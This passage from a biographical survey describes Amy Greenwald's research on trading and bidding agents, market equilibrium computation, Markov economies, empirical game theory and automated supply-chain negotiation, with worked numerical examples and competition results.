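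An agent that considers both possible prices would bid at least 80 for the second night, because paying 80 is better than being left with a useless first night. It then always gets both nights, making 40 in one case and losing 30 in the other, for an average gain of 5.

RoxyBot-06 applied this reasoning to all 28 markets. It repeated the following steps as new prices arrived:

1. **Predict flight prices.** Each flight's price has a hidden trend. RoxyBot updated its estimate of that trend after each price change and calculated the lowest price it could expect.
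2. **Sample hotel prices.** RoxyBot combined its own eight clients with 56 randomly generated ones. It started all hotel prices at zero and raised those for which demand exceeded supply until no shortage remained. Repeating this with new random clients gave a set of possible price lists, or scenarios.
3. **Sample entertainment prices.** It drew these from the records of the previous 40 games.
4. **Choose the bids.** An integer linear program looked for the bids with the highest average profit across all the scenarios, a technique called *sample average approximation*.

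A weakness of the technique is that an agent using it never bids more than the highest price in its samples, since that bid already wins in every scenario. Even if the predictions are perfect, the real price exceeds all S samples with probability 1/(S + 1). With 49 samples, that probability is only 2% for one hotel auction, but the chance that none of the eight prices exceeds its highest sample is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. RoxyBot-06 therefore added scenarios in which one good at a time had the highest possible price.

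The program also simplified the game by assuming that all open hotel auctions would close at the end of the current minute and by treating the other agents' behavior as fixed.

### The 2006 result

Greenwald had reached the finals six times by early 2006, but she and her colleagues describe RoxyBot's tournament record between 2000 and 2006 as unimpressive. The 2006 team was Greenwald, doctoral student Victor Naroditskiy and undergraduate Seong Jae Lee, according to Tarbox's *RoxyBot Receives First Place Award in the International Trading Agent Competition* (2006). In their 2007 conference paper, *RoxyBot-06*, the three report that the agent dominated the preliminary and seeding rounds.

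The finals lasted 165 games over three days. RoxyBot was third after the first day, during which the team had accidentally given it single, fixed predictions for entertainment prices. They corrected this and let it bid on flights twice a minute instead of once. It finished first with about 4,032 points, 0.22 ahead of the University of Michigan's Walverine. Southampton's WhiteDolphin came third with 3,936. The team credited the win to the change in flight bidding.

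A margin that small is weak evidence for one bidding method over another. A statistical adjustment for luck widens RoxyBot's lead to about 12 points, still only 0.3% of its score. The controlled experiments are more informative. Greenwald and her students gave every agent the same price predictions, removed flight and entertainment trading, and closed all hotel auctions after one round of bids. Over 1,000 games in which the agents' own bids set the prices, two versions of sample average approximation scored best, ahead of six methods based on marginal values. When a simulator set the prices instead, they were among the best. The technique was designed for a single round of bidding, as in these experiments, but the tournament showed that it could also compete over many rounds.

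### Lessons from the competition

Greenwald also wrote about the tournament as a whole in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (2002), with Wellman, whose Michigan group had created the travel game, Peter Stone, who led the rival team ATTac, and Peter Wurman. The 2001 winner, livingagents, planned its purchases at the start and never reconsidered them. As with the pricebots, the strategy's success depended on how many others used it. Stone's team later found in simulations that an agent of this type did well among more cautious bidders, but that hotel prices rose sharply when all the agents bid that way.

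In their book *Autonomous Bidding Agents* (2007), Greenwald, Wellman and Stone collected what entrants had learned. Its central lesson is that an agent can separate the problem into predicting prices and choosing the best bids given those predictions, as most successful entrants did. The two agents that predicted hotel prices most accurately in the 2002 competition used quite different methods. ATTac learned from past games, while Walverine calculated the prices at which supply would meet demand. Both took the current game's flight prices into account. The book also covers how to evaluate agents when scores depend on luck and on the other entrants, including the adjustment applied to the 2006 scores.

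Separating prediction from bidding leaves a strategic question open, because prices depend on how all the agents bid in response to their predictions. Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald addressed this in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012). They called a prediction self-confirming if it matches the prices that result when every agent bids optimally against it. They showed that if bidders' private values are independent, bidding optimally against such predictions is an equilibrium of the auction game. This gave RoxyBot's approach a basis in game theory, but exact predictions and optimal bids are hard to compute, and the paper's practical procedures only approximate them.

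## Full professorship and present research group, 2018 to 2026

Greenwald became a full professor on July 1, 2018, eighteen and a half years after she joined Brown. Brown CS News reported at the time that she had recently given a keynote address at Microsoft's Faculty Summit. She leads the computer science department's artificial intelligence group in spring 2026. She teaches Foundations of AI in fall 2026 and both Algorithmic Game Theory and an advanced version of that course in spring 2027. According to Brown University, her research aims to build agents that deal effectively with other agents, human and artificial, and to explain and predict how such interactions develop.

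In 2026, two of Greenwald's 2003 papers won an Influential Paper Award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, given for work at least ten years old. Brown CS's *Amy Greenwald Receives An IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award* (2026) identifies them as a paper on correlated Q-learning, written with Keith Hall, and one on the general theory of regret, written with Amir Jafari. Greenwald said that the Q-learning paper, along with a paper on Nash-Q learning that also won, laid the groundwork for today's multi-agent methods based on deep learning. The regret paper has only about 100 citations, but she said that most modern papers on no-regret learning use its framework and notation, "with many researchers being unaware of its provenance". Citation counts cannot test that claim, since by her account many researchers use the framework without citing the paper.

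### Doctoral students

In August 2026, Brown's directory listed Klara Chura, who works on multi-agent systems and algorithmic game theory, as Greenwald's doctoral student.

Brown CS's *PhD Theses* lists Greenwald as the advisor for Enrique Areyan Viqueira's 2021 thesis, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, another former advisee, has also completed his doctorate. TechCongress' *Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey* describes his later work on making evaluations of the most advanced AI systems more precise.

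Denizalp Goktas came to Brown with one degree in computer science and statistics and another in political science and economics. An undated Brown page lists him as Greenwald's doctoral student, but his papers since February 2025 list his affiliation as Cornell Tech, in New York. Brown CS lists Hall and Jafari as her past students. Sadie Zhao and Yiling Chen, both at Harvard, co-wrote the 2026 paper described below with Greenwald and Goktas.

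### Markets as games in which prices move first

Goktas has been Greenwald's most frequent co-author in this period. ML Anthology's *Greenwald, Amy* lists seven conference papers they co-wrote between 2021 and 2026, plus a workshop version of one. The first, *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021), applies to a market in which buyers have fixed budgets and the supply of each good is fixed. The market is in equilibrium when each buyer spends their budget as well as they can and demand equals supply.

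Goktas and Greenwald treated this market as a Stackelberg game. An imaginary auctioneer first sets prices, and the buyers then choose what they want and can afford. Suppose two buyers with budgets of 2 and 3 each want as much as possible of a single good, and only one unit exists. At a price of 4, they can afford 0.5 and 0.75 units, so demand is 1.25 units and the auctioneer raises the price. At a price of 5, they buy 0.4 and 0.6 units, and demand equals supply.

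To write this as a game, let p be the price and let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts the buyers choose. The auctioneer tries to make the following expression as small as possible, and the buyers try to make it as large as possible:

p + 2 ln x₁ + 3 ln x₂, where p × x₁ ≤ 2 and p × x₂ ≤ 3.

The buyers' best responses are x₁ = 2/p and x₂ = 3/p. Substituting these into the expression gives p − 5 ln p plus a constant. The slope of this function is 1 − 5/p, which is supply minus demand. An auctioneer using gradient descent moves the price against the slope, raising the price when demand exceeds supply and lowering it when supply exceeds demand. If the auctioneer starts at 4 and adds the excess demand each time, the price goes to 4.25, 4.43 and 4.56, and approaches 5.

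Budgets make this harder than the usual problem, in which one side minimizes what the other maximizes. Standard methods assume that neither side's move changes the other's options, but here the price changes what buyers can afford. An auctioneer who ignored this and treated x₁ and x₂ as fixed would see a slope of 1 at every price, and would keep lowering the price however large the shortage became. The correct slope includes the effect of the price on what buyers can afford. Goktas and Greenwald gave two methods that account for this effect and proved that both find a solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays manageable as the required accuracy rises.

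The economist Léon Walras proposed this kind of price adjustment in 1874 and called it *tâtonnement*, French for "groping". It can fail when there are several goods, because a change in one price also shifts demand for the others. In an example by Herbert Scarf, prices circle the equilibrium without reaching it. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2025) addressed this failure in economies where people trade goods they already own.

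Their remedy adds a trial step. The auctioneer calculates the prices that ordinary adjustment would produce, measures excess demand at those prices, and uses that measurement to adjust the original prices. In the one-good example, the trial price is 4.25, where excess demand is about 0.18, so in the simplest version of the method the price moves from 4 to about 4.18. This damps the circling. Goktas and Greenwald proved polynomial-time convergence for a class of economies that includes Scarf's, provided demand does not respond too sharply to prices. In experiments on Scarf's example and on large economies with three standard types of consumer, the method converged every time.

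These guarantees apply to a rule that sets prices centrally and that doesn't have to be profitable for anyone. Each of the 1999 pricebots set a price to benefit one seller, and most of their rules never settled on the equilibrium. The newer results show that equilibrium prices can be computed quickly, but not whether competing sellers would reach them.

### Economies that continue over time

The markets described so far open only once. In a real economy, people also save, borrow and insure themselves against events they cannot foresee. Goktas, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Markov Economies*, modeled an economy with no fixed end, in which each period runs as follows:

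1. Each consumer starts with some goods and observes the current state, which includes everyone's goods and tastes.
2. The consumer buys goods to use now and assets for the future. The total cost cannot exceed the value of the goods they started with.
3. The economy ends with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise it moves to a new random state, where the assets pay out in goods and expire.

Consumers can borrow by selling assets they do not own. Someone whose goods are worth 10 can sell assets worth 2 and spend 12 now, but must deliver in the next period whatever those assets pay. The market may be incomplete, meaning that it has too few kinds of asset to insure against every possible event.

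This is a Markov game with the added rule that the prices set in a period limit what consumers can do in that period. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used games with this feature, called pseudo-games, to study economies. Their model had no sequence of periods, so Goktas and colleagues combined it with Markov games and called the result a *Markov pseudo-game*.

They looked for an equilibrium in which prices and purchases depend only on the current state. In every state, each consumer must be doing as well as possible at the given prices, and total demand must not exceed supply. To prove that such an equilibrium exists, they turned the economy into a game by adding an auctioneer whose payoff is the value of excess demand at the prices it chooses. They showed that the equilibria of this game are exactly those of the economy, and that the game has one under standard assumptions. Earlier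 proofs for equilibria of this kind had covered only economies with one consumer, one good or one asset.

Players in this equilibrium do not have to randomize, unlike players in the two-state game that Greenwald had studied with Martin Zinkevich and Michael Littman. Here they choose from a continuous range of actions, and the assumptions on payoffs ensure that the average of two actions is at least as good for a player as a coin toss between them, so the player can choose the average instead.

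Computing an equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists, and no fast general method is known. Goktas and colleagues instead tried to reduce *exploitability*, the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. This sum is zero at an equilibrium. They trained two neural networks against each other. One outputs policies for all the consumers and the auctioneer, and the other searches for profitable departures from them. Training adjusts the first network to make those departures less profitable.

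The theorem about this method guarantees only that it gets close, in polynomial time, to a point where small changes to the policies barely reduce exploitability. Exploitability at that point may still be well above zero, so the policies may not be an equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues call this guarantee "arguably a relatively weak theoretical conclusion" and rely on experiments to show that the method does better in practice.

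They tested it on randomly generated economies with ten consumers, ten goods, one asset and five states of the world, and compared it with a method macroeconomists already use, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equations that describe an equilibrium. The existing method did well on the measures it was designed to minimize, but less well when the economy moved between states at random. The new method did well on all three measures, including exploitability. It also worked for consumers who need goods in fixed proportions, even though their payoffs lack the smoothness the theorem requires.

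The learned policies also made economic sense. How much the consumers spent immediately depended on their preferences:

| Type of preference | What it means | Share of wealth spent on current consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Goods substitute for one another at fixed rates | 97–98% |
| Cobb-Douglas | Each extra unit of a good adds less than the last | 88–90% |
| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions | Nearly 99% |

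Consumers with Cobb-Douglas preferences saved the most because an extra unit is worth more to them in a lean period than in a rich one. They also invested more when Goktas and colleagues gave the future more weight by raising γ. Both patterns agree with textbook theory. In a larger economy, with 20 consumers, 20 goods, five assets and ten states, exploitability still fell close to zero, but training was less stable and more sensitive to its settings. The experiments tested whether the method can solve the model, but they used only artificial economies, so they don't show how well the model describes a real one.

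### Estimating a game by simulation

Formulas define everything in the Markov economy, including each consumer's payoff. Many other strategic situations are too complicated to describe with formulas, but a program can simulate them. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of methods for turning such simulations into games that researchers can solve. Michael Wellman had worked with Greenwald on the Trading Agent Competition, and Karl Tuyls was at Meta. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey in 2025.

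A typical analysis repeats four steps:

1. Choose a few candidate strategies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times, and record each player's average payoff.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game that has these averages as its payoffs.
4. Search for a new strategy that would do better against that equilibrium. If there is one, add it to the candidates and start again.

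In Greenwald's pricebot experiments, for example, one of five derivative followers could earn more by switching to the myoptimal rule, so five derivative followers are not an equilibrium of the game in which sellers choose between those two rules.

An estimated payoff always contains some error. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true payoff, a player at an equilibrium of the estimated game could gain at most 0.02 in the true game by switching to another candidate strategy, because the current strategy could look 0.01 too good and the alternative 0.01 too bad. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many simulations. The number of strategy combinations also grows quickly. Five players with ten strategies each have 100,000 combinations, or 2,002 if the players are interchangeable. The result doesn't cover strategies that nobody has tried, so the search in the fourth step is essential.

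Areyan Viqueira's thesis applied this approach to the design of markets, as did *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2019), which he and Greenwald wrote with Cyrus Cousins and Yasser Mohammad. For example, a designer can choose an auction's minimum price by simulating the auction at several possible minimums, estimating how bidders would behave in equilibrium at each one, and picking the one with the best outcome. A biography published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, lists wireless spectrum auctions and online advertising exchanges as applications of her work.

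Greenwald has also continued to work on single-agent reinforcement learning. In 2025, she published a paper with Zechen Wu and Ronald Parr on estimating the value of one way of acting from data collected under another. They showed that several standard methods solve the same system of linear equations in different ways, which helps explain why one method can converge where another fails.

### The supply-chain negotiation league

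Since 2019, Greenwald and her students have entered the Supply Chain Management League of the International Automated Negotiation Agents Competition. Each agent manages a factory that buys raw materials, turns them into products and sells them. Unlike the Trading Agent Competition, the league has no posted prices or auctions, so an agent has to negotiate every purchase and sale with other agents. Greenwald has also held a visiting appointment at the artificial intelligence research center of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

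She and Areyan Viqueira came second in August 2019, at a conference in Macao. Brown CS's *Areyan, Greenwald Take Second Place* explains that their agent drew on the newsvendor model, a classic way of deciding how much to stock when leftovers are worthless. Suppose a factory makes a product for 4 per unit and sells it for 10, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The 60th unit has a 41% chance of selling, so it brings in 4.10 on average and is just worth making. The 70th brings in only 3.10 on average, so the factory should make about 60 units. The agent had the harder task of planning over many periods in which demand kept changing and depended on price.

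Much of the work in 2019 went into scheduling production, so the organizers simplified the rules for 2020 to let entrants concentrate on negotiating. Brown CS credits Greenwald with "multiple wins" in 2021 with three teams of students, but it also counts the second place in 2019 as a win.

Students Arnie He and Akash Singirikonda, coached by Greenwald, finished second in a 2024 competition. It took place in Auckland in May at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, although Brown's notice places it at IJCAI, a general AI conference held in South Korea that August.

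They named their team MatchingPennies, after the game in which each player has to be unpredictable. The name also refers to the two parts of their strategy, which the agent balances. "Matching" means using a linear program to find a set of offers whose quantities add up to what the factory needs, and "pennies" means paying more attention to price when answering offers.

Suppose the factory needs ten units and has four offers: 3 units at a price of 12 each, 4 at 10, 6 at 11 and 7 at 11. An agent that considered only price might accept the 4 units at 10 and be left six short. If it considered only quantity, it would rate buying 3 and 7 units, for a total of 113, the same as buying 4 and 6, for 106. An agent that considered both would choose the second pair. In the league, an agent conducts several such negotiations at once, and it is uncertain which of its own offers the others will accept.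 Other agents can also learn to exploit predictable behavior, so negotiating agents usually need to randomize. He and Greenwald were still working on automated negotiation in the summer of 2024.

### Public statements and school outreach

Greenwald's public comments on AI mostly concern her own field. Maria Konnikova's "When AI Meets Its Match" (March 2024) covered her research on computer poker. The Google-sponsored feature appeared in *Dialogues*, which *The Atlantic*'s marketing studio produced with Google's support, according to Fonts In Use's *Dialogues magazine*. Greenwald does not appear to have taken a public position on AI risk or regulation, or to have signed an open letter on either.

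By 2018 Greenwald led Brown's chapter of igniteCS, a Google initiative in which university students volunteer to teach basic computer science in nearby underserved public schools. According to her AAAI biography, she has led several such programs, in which Brown undergraduates teach public school students in and around Providence.
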